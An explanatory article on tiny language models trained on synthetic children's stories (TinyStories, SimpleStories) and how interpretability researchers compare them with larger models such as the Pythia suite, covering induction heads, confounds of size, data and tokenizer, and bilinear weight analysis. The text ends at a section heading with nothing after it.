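# Tiny language models trained on synthetic text as the smallest step in studying larger models

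## What is a tiny model trained on synthetic text, and what is a size ladder?

A tiny story model is a language model with roughly one to fifty million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on short, simple stories written by a larger language model. Eldan and Li (2023), in *TinyStories*, introduced the best-known collection of such stories, which uses only words that a three- or four-year-old would understand. They found that models with fewer than ten million parameters trained on this collection could write several paragraphs of fluent English, while models of around 125 million parameters trained on ordinary text rarely stayed coherent for more than a few words. Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, released a newer family of five models with 1.25 to 35 million parameters, each of which trains within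 12 hours on a single graphics processor.

People want these models mostly for research rather than for their stories. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computations a trained network performs, and these models are small enough to analyze almost completely. Nobody can do that with the largest language models, which have billions or trillions of parameters. Researchers therefore use a size ladder, a series of models of increasing size, to see what changes and what stays the same as models grow. Tiny story models are the smallest on the ladder, and researchers hope that what they find in them also holds in larger models.

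### From a story sentence to a prediction

Given the opening "Jack was hungry, so he went looking for", which Eldan and Li use as a test, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the pieces of text produced by a program called a tokenizer. In simple stories most tokens are whole words, though the tokenizer may split a longer word into pieces such as "decor" and "ations". During training, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. To do well on this sentence, a model needs some grammar, since a noun phrase should follow, and some link between hunger and food.

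The model first turns each token into an embedding, a learned list of numbers (256 of them in the SimpleStories model with 5 million parameters). This list is the starting value of a running vector for that position in the text, and every later part of the model adds its output to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these vectors the residual stream and describes the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

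Each layer has two kinds of parts, attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, and we leave out some rescaling steps, the standard layer computes

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Over all the layers, the result is the sum of the original embedding and everything that any head or MLP has added. Researchers can therefore examine what each term contributed, which is a large part of why it is possible at all to analyze transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, piece by piece.

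An attention head moves information from one position to another. At every position it computes a query, a key and a value, each a short vector read off the residual stream. The attention that position $t$ pays to an earlier position $s$ (or to itself) depends on how well the query at $t$ matches the key at $s$:

$$A_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_s/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{r \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_r/\sqrt{d})},$$

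where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. The head then adds up the values, weighted by attention, and writes the result into the stream at $t$. In the example, a head at "he" might attend to "Jack" and bring over the information that "he" is a boy called Jack. The queries and keys settle where the information comes from, and the values settle what gets moved. The two can be studied separately.

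The MLP works on one position at a time. It typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the stream by adding its own fixed vector back in. For example, a neuron might respond after phrases about searching and make names of things more likely as the next token. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at the final position, here "for", into one score per token in the vocabulary. A last step converts these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

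Elhage and colleagues also consider a transformer with no layers, only an embedding and an unembedding. It can use only the current token to predict the next one. It could learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", but when predicting the word after "for", it couldn't use the earlier words about Jack or his hunger.

### Features, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a model represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes while processing a text). *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the token "dog", whose features might include "animal", "pet" and "has four legs".

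Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. In the classic example, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, found a neuron in an image model that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They could find nothing that the three have in common. Such neurons make a network's connections harder to interpret, because when one neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible relations. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network packs more features into its activations than it has dimensions, so features have to share neurons. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still class this as a hypothesis for large language models, since polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own.

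A mechanism is a computation inside a model that produces a given behaviour, described by what its parts do. A circuit is the set of parts and connections that carries out the mechanism. The distinction matters when comparing two models, because they could run the same mechanism on quite different circuits, with different heads in different layers.

To test whether a part belongs to a circuit, researchers ablate it. They switch it off, usually by replacing its activations with zeros or with an average over many texts, let the rest of the model run as normal, and see which behaviour suffers. Barez and colleagues turn this into a score. If $M$ measures performance on the behaviour,

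$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{with the part ablated})}{M(\text{intact model})}.$$

Suppose a model completes 80 per cent of repeated names correctly, but only 20 per cent when a certain attention head is ablated. The head's necessity for that behaviour is 0.75. This number means little without comparing it to the effect of ablating random parts of the same size, because any damage tends to make a model somewhat worse.

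### How an induction head works

The best-understood mechanism in language models is induction, in which the model finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. For example, if a story reads "Captain Jack was hungry, so he went looking for a snack. His sister called out: Captain", the next token should be "Jack". A two-head circuit can make this prediction as follows.

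1. In an early layer, a previous-token head works at every position. At the first "Jack" it attends one step back, to "Captain", and writes into the stream at "Jack" the information that the preceding token was "Captain".
2. In a later layer, an induction head computes its query at the second "Captain", which is now the current token. The query amounts to a search for positions whose preceding token was "Captain".
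3. The key at "Jack" matches, thanks to what the previous-token head wrote there. The induction head therefore attends to "Jack". It does not attend to the first "Captain", although that is the identical token.
4. The induction head copies the identity of "Jack" into the stream at the current position, which raises the score of "Jack" as the next token.

Elhage and colleagues call the shift in the keys the central trick. It also explains why they found induction heads only in models with at least two attention layers, since the second head depends on the first head's output. When the context contains no earlier "Captain", the induction head attends to the first token of the text and contributes almost nothing.

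A correct "Jack" doesn't prove that any of this happened, because a model that had read hundreds of stories about a Captain Jack could produce the name from memory. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, avoid this problem by testing heads on a repeated sequence of random tokens. They count a head as an induction head if it attends to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raises that token's score (copying). English statistics don't help predict random tokens, so the test applies equally to models trained on children's stories and models trained on web pages. Showing that induction heads recur across such models requires further evidence.

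### Pythia, the standard ladder

Comparing models of different sizes from different developers shows little about the effect of size, because the models also differ in their data, design and training. The research group EleutherAI built the Pythia suite to avoid this problem. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order. They put consistency ahead of getting the best out of each model. They trained each model on about 300 billion tokens from the Pile, a large curated collection of English-language datasets. They also trained a second copy of each model on a version of the Pile without near-duplicate documents.

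Two smaller rungs came later. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-14M-deduped* model card, interpretability researchers had asked for a smaller model with the same training setup. The full ladder now looks like this:

| Model | Layers | Width of residual stream | Heads per layer | Parameters outside the embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-14M | 6 | 128 | 4 | 1.2 million |
| Pythia-31M | 6 | 256 | 8 | 4.7 million |
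| Pythia-70M | 6 | 512 | 8 | 18.9 million |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 12 | 85 million |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 1,024 | 16 | 302 million |
| Pythia-1B | 16 | 2,048 | 8 | 806 million |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 16 | 1.2 billion |
| Pythia-2.8B | 32 | 2,560 | 32 | 2.5 billion |
| Pythia-6.9B | 32 | 4,096 | 32 | 6.4 billion |
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 5,120 | 40 | 11.3 billion |

The models' depth and width do not increase regularly from one rung to the next. The three smallest models all have six layers and differ mainly in width, while the step from 410 million to 1 billion parameters makes the model wider and shallower. A larger model on this ladder can therefore be wider without being deeper, so a mechanism that needs depth could behave differently across the sizes from one that needs width.

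EleutherAI also saved 154 checkpoints of each Pythia model, which are copies of its parameters at different points in training: one before training began, ten at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every thousand steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Researchers can use these checkpoints to find out when a mechanism forms and compare the timing across model sizes.

With only one training run per size, a difference between two models could be due to chance. Each run begins from a seed, a random starting point, and two models of the same size trained from different seeds differ only by chance. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) therefore trained nine more seeds for each of the five sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, varying both the initial parameters and the way documents were grouped into batches. Average accuracy hardly changed between seeds, but individual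 answers did. On two multiple-choice science tests, models of the same size agreed only moderately, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A difference between two sizes has to be larger than this variation between seeds before it can be attributed to size.

### The assumption, and the confound

Applying a finding from a tiny story model to models higher on the ladder relies on an assumption usually called universality, which Olah and colleagues named and worded this way: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They offered it as a speculation. Their evidence, which they called anecdotal, was that detectors for curves and a few other simple patterns kept appearing in different image models. If universality is true, interpretability researchers could build something like a periodic table and look things up in it. If it is mostly false,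 Olah and colleagues thought, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stop changing every year.

Barez and colleagues distinguish strong universality, the claim that models' internal representations converge on a common form, from weak universality, the claim that models learn the same algorithms but may encode them differently. The evidence for the strong version is fragile, and the weak version is somewhat better supported. The weak version is enough for most uses of tiny story models. An induction head in a four-layer model need not be in the same place as one in Pythia-12B, as long as both do the same computation. But Barez and colleagues add that convergence depends on model size, architecture and training data. All three differ in the usual comparison between a tiny story model and a Pythia model.

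Moving from a tiny story model to the Pythia ladder changes both the model's size and its training distribution (the statistical make-up of its text), so the comparison alone cannot show which of the two caused a difference. If a mechanism appears in Pythia-160M but not in the tiny model, the tiny model may have been too small for it. Or learning it may never help predict children's stories, in which case a model of any size trained on them would lack it too. The amount of text also changes, from roughly 450 million words in the whole English SimpleStories collection to 300 billion tokens for Pythia.

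Even the difference in size depends on whether embedding parameters are counted. Biderman and colleagues advise leaving them out for most analyses. Finke and colleagues, who are interested in the smallest model that can write grammatical English, want every parameter counted, and they point out that TinyStories-33M has 68 million in total. That makes it slightly smaller than Pythia-70M by total count, but it is clearly larger without embeddings. SimpleStories-5M and Pythia-31M both have six layers of width 256, and most of the difference between the sizes in their names comes from vocabulary. Comparing those two would come much closer to changing only the text, though their tokenizers and length of training would still differ.

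Eldan and Li built TinyStories to ask whether small models write badly because English is intrinsically hard, or because ordinary corpora also require them to learn facts from every field. In one demonstration, a story model with 28 million parameters and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion and was trained on general text, both continue a story in which Jane tastes Tom's soup and makes a face. In the small model's version, Jane finds the soup too bitter, and Tom apologises and offers bread and cheese. In GPT-2 XL's version, the soup is "too old" and Jane soon announces that she likes it old and fresh. This direct comparison shows that training on simpler text can outweigh a fiftyfold disadvantage in size, at least on simple stories. But it compares only what the models write, not whether they share any mechanism. Most of the evidence about mechanisms is indirect, with one team finding something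 in a story model and another finding something similar in a larger model trained on other text.

Papers still confuse the effects of model size with those of training text. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a TinyStories model with five layers of width 256, whose neurons specialise in surface syntax, characters' states and simple narrative conventions. The paper attributes the absence of features for world knowledge and abstract reasoning to limited capacity, saying that these "lie outside what this scale can represent". That may be right, but TinyStories deliberately leaves out most factual knowledge, so a much bigger model trained on it might lack the same features. Pythia-31M would be a good model to check, because it has the same width and only one more layer but was trained on the Pile.

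## How are the story datasets and model families made?

OpenAI's language models wrote both TinyStories and SimpleStories. Getting variety was the hard part, because a model asked repeatedly for a children's story writes much the same one each time, even at a high temperature (a setting that makes its choice of words more random). The prompts for both datasets therefore include randomly chosen elements.

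### The TinyStories recipe

Eldan and Li collected about 1,500 basic words and sorted them into nouns, verbs and adjectives. For every story, they randomly drew one noun, one verb and one adjective, along with a random subset of story features, such as dialogue, a plot twist, a bad ending or a moral. They then asked GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, OpenAI's best models in early 2023, for a short story that combined all of these in very simple words.

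In the sample prompt, the three words are "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", and the story must contain a dialogue and end badly. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl called Lily who decorates her room in an ancient house. Thunder then shakes the house, and the roof falls on her decorations. Unusual word combinations like this one spread the stories over the whole vocabulary.

Eldan and Li also made TinyStories-Instruct, a variant in which instructions precede each story. The instructions can be a list of words to use, a sentence to include, a list of features or a short plot summary. In one experiment, they removed every entry that combined a summary with a word list. A model with 33 million parameters trained on the rest could still write a story that followed both, although they show only one example.

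Eldan and Li named their released models 1M, 3M, 9M, 28M and 33M, and added one model with a single layer and one with two. All of them use GPT-Neo, an open transformer design in which some layers can use only the previous 256 tokens. The context length, the most text a model can process at once, is 512 tokens. Eldan and Li kept only the 10,000 most common of the 50,257 tokens in the GPT-Neo tokenizer's vocabulary. Each model trains within 30 hours on one V100, a 2017 graphics processor.

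### What width and depth change in the stories

The models' differences are easy to see in their completions. In one prompt, Lucy climbs a ladder, the ladder falls, and she is stuck at the top when a park ranger shouts to her. In another, Alice asks her mother, "Can cows fly?"

| Model | What happens to Lucy | Alice's mother's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1M, 8 layers | Lucy announces that she is going to help, and they go to the park | "Yes, let's go!" |
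| 28M, 8 layers | Lucy explains that the ladder fell, and the ranger lifts her down | "No, sweetheart, cows can't fly." |
| 21M, 1 layer | Lucy "quickly climbed up the ladder and rescued Lucy" | "Yes!" |
| GPT2-XL, 1.5 billion | Lucy climbs a rock, crawls to a cliff and finally reaches the top | "I suppose not, but the cows are allowed to fly" |

The one-layer model writes grammatical sentences but loses track of who is where. Across a few dozen prompts of this kind, Eldan and Li found that knowledge of facts depended more on a model's width, while keeping track of the context depended more on its number of layers. The one-layer model got some facts right but failed every prompt that tested context. The narrowest model missed every fact but sometimes stayed consistent with the context.

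For a broader measure, they had each model complete about 50 story openings ten times each, and asked GPT-4 to grade the completions out of ten as if a student had written them.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width 64, 8 layers | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.7 |
| Width 128, 8 layers | 7.2 | 7.1 | 6.0 |
| Width 768, 8 layers | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| Width 768, 1 layer | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
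| GPT-2 large, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The biggest jump is in consistency when the width doubles from 64 to 128. Grammar levels off early, and the best story models nearly match GPT-4 on it but score well below it on creativity. Depth matters most for following instructions. At width 768, the instruction-following score rises from 5.8 with one layer to 8.0 with two, and adding six more layers raises it by only 0.4.

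These direct comparisons also assess only the text the models write, and they favour the story models. Every prompt is the start of a children's story, and the judge, GPT-4, wrote part of the story models' training data. GPT-2 large's low score therefore does not measure how well it handles other kinds of text.

### SimpleStories, the current replacement

Interpretability researchers used TinyStories heavily and grew dissatisfied with it. *SimpleStories* (Finke, 2025) cites a list of project ideas from the safety organisation Apollo Research, which asked for an improved version because TinyStories is "very formulaic, small, and has unusual unicode characters in it". In *Introducing SimpleStories*, Finke, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), who made the replacement, also criticised TinyStories for incoherent plots and a loosely controlled vocabulary that included complex and even misspelled words.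 *SimpleStories* adds that the dataset contains duplicates and graphic violence, and lacks labels showing what each story is about.

Their own dataset has about two million stories in English and two million in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper OpenAI model from 2024. Each prompt sets a theme, a topic, a writing style and a narrative feature, rather than three words. In the published example, these are responsibility, secret societies, "lyric" and inner monologue. Half the prompts also specify a point of grammar, such as relative clauses, and a third give the writer a persona, such as a pedant or "someone evil". The themes include betrayal, deception and scheming because the team wanted the stories to be useful for AI alignment research.

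Each prompt also fixes the first letter and part of speech of the story's first word, for example a noun beginning with "p". This may be both the simplest and the most effective way to vary the stories. Each token depends on those before it, so stories that begin differently tend to continue differently. One request can produce up to a dozen stories with the same settings, which saves money and gives researchers several versions of one idea.

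The settings also serve as labels, though some are weak. Finke and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini 200 stories and asked it to pick the right label from the full list. It identified the topic 49 per cent of the time, the theme 22.5 per cent, the narrative feature 15.5 per cent and the style 14.5 per cent. Random guessing among the 23 styles would be right about 4 per cent of the time, so the style is still somewhat detectable in the text. Simple classifiers that read the trained models' activations did better than GPT-4o-mini for all but the smallest model, so its low scores are partly due to its own limits rather than the stories. Still, some stories labelled "noir" may not read like noir.

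### How varied the stories are

Finke and colleagues compared the English half of SimpleStories with TinyStories on several measures. A template here is one of the dataset's 100 most common sequences of six parts of speech. The reading grade is a standard formula's estimate of the American school year a text suits.

| Measure | TinyStories | SimpleStories |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 175 | 225 |
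| Reading grade | 2.55 | 3.08 |
| Most common four-word phrase | "once upon a time", in 59.4% of stories | "took a deep breath", in 7.5% of stories |
| Stories with at least one template | 100% | 88.9% |
| Templates per word | 0.026 | 0.016 |

The more varied stories are about half a school year harder to read. The drop in repeated phrases is probably larger than it looks, because a longer story has more room for any given phrase. SimpleStories still has its own repeated phrases and names. About 3.7 per cent of its stories contain "felt a spark of", 3.5 per cent "felt a rush of" and 3.1 per cent "felt the weight of", and many of the children in them are called Mia or Leo.

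GPT-4o-mini also rated SimpleStories as far more diverse than the other dataset in style and content, and about equally simple. These ratings are weaker evidence than the phrase counts, because the model was rating its own writing. The phrase counts are also more relevant to interpretability, because a stock phrase can become a strong direct link between two tokens in a model's weights.

### How much of the improvement comes from the tokenizer

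The SimpleStories models use Llama, a more recent transformer design from Meta, and a tokenizer made for the dataset. The tokenizer has only 4,096 tokens. Finke and colleagues built it from a starting set that includes common English prefixes and suffixes such as "un" and "ing". Each model trains within 12 hours on one A100, a graphics processor from 2020.

A GPT-based judge then scored 200 stories from each model from 0 to 100 for originality, coherence, grammar and overall quality. SimpleStories-35M beat TinyStories-33M on all four, though only narrowly on grammar. Some of this lead seems to come from the tokenizer rather than the stories. When Finke and colleagues trained the same SimpleStories model with GPT-2's tokenizer instead of their own, it scored 26.7 points lower on coherence and 27.5 points lower on quality, and lost most of its advantage on some measures. It did worse even though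 GPT-2's larger vocabulary increased its size from 35 million to 65 million parameters.

A likely reason is that a small vocabulary gives the model more practice with each token. Finke and colleagues did not make a matching tokenizer for TinyStories, so the experiment doesn't show how much the stories themselves contributed. They retrained TinyStories-33M with the Llama design, which improved its originality and coherence but did not close the gap. The error bars cover variation between stories from one model but not between seeds, although gaps of over 25 points are unlikely to come from the seed alone.

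All the models in this experiment are tiny, so it is only indirect evidence about larger ones. But the experiment does mean that anyone who compares a SimpleStories model with a Pythia model has to consider their tokenizers as well as their size and training text. Pythia's tokenizer has a vocabulary about twelve times as large, and the two models may receive the same word as different numbers of tokens.

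SimpleStories now distributes a second version of its models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The new models were trained for more passes through the data, use a vocabulary cut to 4,019 tokens, and come with checkpoints saved during training, so researchers can study how a mechanism forms, as they can with Pythia.

### Why "33M" can mean 68 million

The number in a model's name is a poor guide to its size, mainly because of the embeddings. For a standard transformer with $L$ layers, width $d$ and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, the number of parameters is roughly

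$$N \approx 12Ld^2 + Vd.$$

The first term is the number of parameters in the layers, each of which has $4d^2$ for attention and $8d^2$ for the MLP. The second term is the size of the embedding matrix, which has one row of $d$ numbers per token and also serves as the unembedding in many small models. The first term is much larger than the second in a large model, but not necessarily in a tiny one.

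TinyStories-33M has four layers of width 768 and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The formula gives 28 million parameters in the layers and 39 million in the embeddings, and a table of token positions brings the total to the 68 million that Finke and colleagues report. SimpleStories-5M has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256, so its embedding matrix has only about one million parameters.

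TinyStories-1M, the smallest TinyStories model, has the most misleading name. In *Actual number of parameters?* on Hugging Face, the user keenanpepper counted 3,745,984 parameters, of which 3,216,448 are embeddings. Neither the total nor the remaining half a million or so matches the name. keenanpepper then noticed that Eldan and Li had trained with a vocabulary of only 10,000 tokens. An embedding matrix of that size would bring the total to 1,169,536, which does match. If this is right, about 40,000 rows of the published matrix belong to tokens that never appeared in training, and researchers who analyse the model's embeddings should leave those rows out.

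Finke and colleagues say instead that the parameter counts in the TinyStories model names exclude the embeddings. Neither explanation fits the whole family. By the formula, TinyStories-33M has about 28 million parameters without embeddings and 36 million with embeddings for a 10,000-token vocabulary. The newer names aren't always exact either. Hugging Face lists 41.2 million parameters for *SimpleStories 35M* (Sreedhara, 2025), an early version of the largest SimpleStories model.

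Different ways of counting parameters can also hide a useful comparison. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a model trained on part of the Pile that is almost the same size as TinyStories-33M when both are counted the same way, although the paper gives its size as 67 million parameters. Like TinyStories-33M, it has four layers of width 768, and its vocabulary is 50,277 tokens. The two models encode positions differently and have different numbers of attention heads, but the main difference is their training text. Few pairs of existing models come closer to separating the effect of stories from the effect of size.

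### Other families

Researchers have trained several more families on the same two datasets. Karpathy (2023) released Llama 2 models with 15, 42 and 110 million parameters, trained on TinyStories for llama2.c, a project for running such models with a short C program. The group delphi-suite offers much smaller models, down to about 50,000 parameters, trained on a cleaned second version of TinyStories. Some of them use Mamba, a design that carries information forward in a running summary of fixed size instead of using attention heads. Researchers can use these to check whether a finding about story models holds outside transformers.

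Noa Nabeshima's *TinyModel* is designed to be easy to analyse. It has four layers and 44 million parameters, and leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that complicates the analysis of most transformers. It comes with ready-made sparse autoencoders and transcoders for finding features. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, and transcoders are sparse networks trained to approximate a layer's output from its input. The tokenizer replaces every token outside the 10,000 most common with a single "unknown" token, so the model uses no parameters for rare tokens.

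*Spectral Reach* (2026), a study of how models improve as they grow, covers the widest range of sizes. It includes eight Llama 2 models with 1.2 to 134 million parameters, each trained for one pass through SimpleStories with the same batch size and number of steps. The largest is well beyond what counts as tiny, which makes the series valuable for comparing tiny models with larger ones trained on the same text.

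| Models | Training text | Design | Total parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | TinyStories | GPT-Neo | 3.7 million |
| TinyStories-3M, 9M and 28M | TinyStories | GPT-Neo | roughly 8, 20 and 50 million |
| TinyStories-33M | TinyStories | GPT-Neo | 68 million |
| SimpleStories | SimpleStories | Llama | 1.25, 5, 11, 30 and 35 million |
| Karpathy | TinyStories | Llama 2 | 15, 42 and 110 million |
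| *TinyModel* | TinyStories, second version | Transformer without layer normalisation | 44 million |
| delphi-suite | TinyStories, second version, cleaned | Llama 2 and Mamba | about 50,000 to 25.6 million |
| *Spectral Reach* | SimpleStories | Llama 2 | 1.2 to 134 million |
| *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* | Part of the Pile | Standard transformer | 67 million |

The totals for the three middle TinyStories models come from the formula above, with the full vocabulary.

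Hobbyists also adapt the existing models. One made *IllaryiaStories-1M* by training TinyStories-1M further on 500,000 stories written by GPT-4 alone, to avoid the weaker ones by GPT-3.5. Researchers who download a story model therefore need to check the model's actual size and which version of the dataset it was trained on.

### What the stories leave out

Neither recipe produces program code. The closest SimpleStories comes is the story topic "robots and technology". A model trained on SimpleStories sees almost no examples of closing brackets or keeping track of a variable, so lacking a mechanism for these tasks would not show that the model is too small to learn one.

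SimpleStories leaves out rare facts much as TinyStories does. GPT-4o-mini was prompted to take names from a fixed list or make them up from common words, which keeps out most real people and places. A few facts still appear in such stories. When Eldan and Li had their TinyStories models complete a scene in which a character asks what language people speak in France, the four-layer 33M model answered French, the 28M model English and the one-layer model Spanish. Such examples are too few to support much study of how models store facts.

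Most of these models are also trained on only one language. Finke and colleagues published Japanese stories but evaluated only the English ones. Two projects extend the approach to other languages. *TF3-RO-50M* (2026) describes compact Romanian models trained from scratch on synthetic moral fables, with tokenizers made for Romanian. *Multilingual TinyStories* (2026) covers 17 languages of India and its neighbours, but it is small, with about 133,000 stories and 94 million tokens. Its token counts need checking before anyone compares models across languages. The 4,870 Manipuri stories average about 15 tokens each, while the Santali stories average more than 1,300, a gap far too wide to come from differences in story length.

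The datasets also lack long documents. The stories average 175 or 225 words, so most fit easily into a context of 512 tokens, and training on them does not reward a model for remembering details from several pages back. *Sparse Transformer* also attributes the absence of features for long-range dependencies to its model's small size, but even a much larger model could not have learned them from these stories.

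## How far can a tiny story model be fully explained?

When Eldan and Li first examined the inside of their own models in 2023, they suggested that small networks might be easier to interpret, but called their evidence preliminary. Since then, researchers have mostly made progress by changing the models so that their neurons or weights are easier to read, or by changing what they count as a part of the model.

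### Sixteen heads and six neurons

To study attention, Eldan and Li used a model with one layer, a width of 1,024 and 16 heads. They plotted where each head attended in a short story, partly written by the model, in which Lucy can't find her banana and Tom helps her look for it in the park. Several heads attended based on distance alone, with each token attending to tokens a set number of places back. That distance varied from head to head. Other heads attended based on meaning. In one, "the" and "a" attended to "banana". In another, they attended to "park", and in a third, most words attended to "Tom" and "Lucy". Eldan and Li thought this made sense, since nearby words are usually enough to predict "the" or a comma, while predicting the nouns a story is about requires looking further back.

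The banana head also shows why attention patterns can mislead. In the phrase "the park", "the" attended to "banana", yet the model correctly wrote "park". An attention pattern shows where a head gets information, but only an ablation could show whether that information affected the prediction.

The TinyStories paper ran 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, through TinyStories-1M and listed the tokens on which individual neurons were most active. The first neuron in the next-to-last layer responded to pronouns that were the subject of a sentence, and the second to action verbs such as "pushed" and "kicked". The first neuron in the layer before that responded to adjectives. The most strongly activated neuron in the whole model responded when a story introduced its main character. The paper also examined the first two neurons of layer 12 in GPT2-XL and found no apparent role for either.

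The comparison between the tiny story model and the much larger GPT2-XL is direct, but it covers four of about 2,000 neurons in the story model and two of about 300,000 in GPT2-XL. It also favours the story model, because the test sentences for both models came from children's stories. A GPT2-XL neuron that responds to legal citations would respond only weakly to anything in these stories, so its top examples would look like a random mixture.

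### Reading a model from its weights

A list of examples doesn't show what a neuron does on other text. A model's weights are the same whatever text it reads, but the MLP makes them hard to interpret. In a common design, a neuron outputs zero unless its total input is positive. Whether it is active therefore depends on everything in the residual stream, so we can't predict how much one token will contribute.

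Lee Sharkey suggested a way round this in *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023). In a bilinear layer, each neuron takes two weighted sums of the residual stream $x$ and multiplies them:

$$g(x) = (Wx)\odot(Vx),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry. Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the two weight vectors of neuron $a$, and let $c_{o,a}$ be how much that neuron's output raises the score of the next token $o$. The MLP's whole contribution to the score of $o$ is then

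$$\sum_a c_{o,a}\,(w_a^\top x)(v_a^\top x) = x^\top Q_o\, x, \qquad Q_o = \sum_a c_{o,a}\, w_a v_a^\top.$$

This is a quadratic form, a weighted sum of products of pairs of inputs. Each possible next token has its own matrix $Q_o$ containing the weights. Both sides of $Q_o$ are multiplied by the same $x$, so we can make the matrix symmetric by averaging it with its transpose, without changing any score.

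In a one-layer model, $x$ is the embedding $e_i$ of the current token $i$ plus whatever the attention heads have added, which we can call $r$. Substituting $x = e_i + r$ gives

$$x^\top Q_o\, x = e_i^\top Q_o\, e_i + 2\,e_i^\top Q_o\, r + r^\top Q_o\, r.$$

The first term depends only on the current token. The current token also affects the score directly, because its embedding passes along the residual stream to the unembedding vector $u_o$. Adding the two gives one entry of the bigram table:

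$$T_{i\to o} = u_o^\top e_i + e_i^\top Q_o\, e_i.$$

Without layer normalisation, the current token $i$ adds exactly $T_{i\to o}$ to the score of $o$, whatever the earlier words were. We could also run an ordinary MLP on a single embedding and record the scores, but they would not be a fixed part of the total once attention added something to the residual stream.

### A worked example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and the MLP has one neuron, with $w = (1, 0)$ and $v = (0.5, 2)$. The neuron raises the score of "pigs" by an amount equal to its activation. The current token, "little", has embedding $(1, 0)$, and its direct path gives "pigs" a score of 0.5.

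With no context, the neuron's two sums are 1 and 0.5, so its activation is 0.5. The table entry for "little" followed by "pigs" is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$.

Suppose the story contains "three little", and an attention head has copied $(0, 1)$ from "three" into the stream. The stream is now $(1, 1)$, the neuron's sums are 1 and 2.5, and the total score of "pigs" is $0.5 + 2.5 = 3$. Two thirds of that score comes from "three" and "little" together, and the table doesn't include that part.

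The table leaves out everything attention does, including induction, tracking characters and any other use of earlier words. Its entries are also scores rather than probabilities, so a large entry for "pigs" means little if a dozen other tokens have larger entries in the same row.

### What the weights of story models contain

Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024), in *Weight-based Decomposition*, applied this method to a one-layer bilinear model with 22 million parameters, trained on a cleaned copy of TinyStories. They left out layer normalisation without affecting how well the model predicted text. In the model's table, the strongest tokens after "girl" include "named", "who" and "nodded", and the tokens that most promote "girl" are "little", "the" and "young".

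Pearce and colleagues could also separate the direct path from the MLP. In a narrower model, the strongest direct links were between nearly fixed pairs, such as "each" followed by "other". The MLP's strongest links were for word beginnings with several possible endings, such as "capt", "st" and "pre". Some of these links were odd. The MLP linked "capt" more strongly to the endings of "captured" and even "captained" than to that of "captain", which is surely the most likely of the three in a children's story. The researchers suspect noise, or a side effect of fitting so many pairs into a small matrix.

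Finke and colleagues used the same kind of table, with about 10 million entries, to compare models trained on TinyStories and SimpleStories. They found more links between whole words in the TinyStories model.

The middle term of the expansion, $2\,e_i^\top Q_o\,r$, recovers some of what the table misses. If a head attends to one earlier token, this term gives the joint effect of that token and the current one on the prediction of the next. Pearce and colleagues looked for pairs that predict a quotation mark. For one head, 99 of the 100 strongest pairs combined an earlier verb of speech, such as "shouted" or "whispered", with a comma or colon as the current token. Another head mostly closed quotations, and its strongest pairs combined an earlier quotation mark with a current punctuation mark. These rules come directly from the weights, but how much a rule matters in a given story depends on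 where the head attends.

To summarise a whole matrix $Q_o$, they split it into eigenvectors, directions that don't interact with one another:

$$x^\top Q_o\, x = \sum_k \lambda_k\,(z_k^\top x)^2.$$

Each term measures how far the stream lies along one direction $z_k$, squares the result and multiplies it by a weight $\lambda_k$. For the output "swim", one direction with a positive weight responded to stories about water animals, and one with a negative weight responded to water that people don't swim in, such as puddles and baths. The strongest positive direction was less clear, responding both to "love to" and to people putting on clothes, where "swim" would be the start of "swimsuit". To get results this clear, the team had to subtract what "swim" has in common with nine other verbs, because otherwise most directions responded to grammar that applies to any verb.

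### From one layer to six, and to web text

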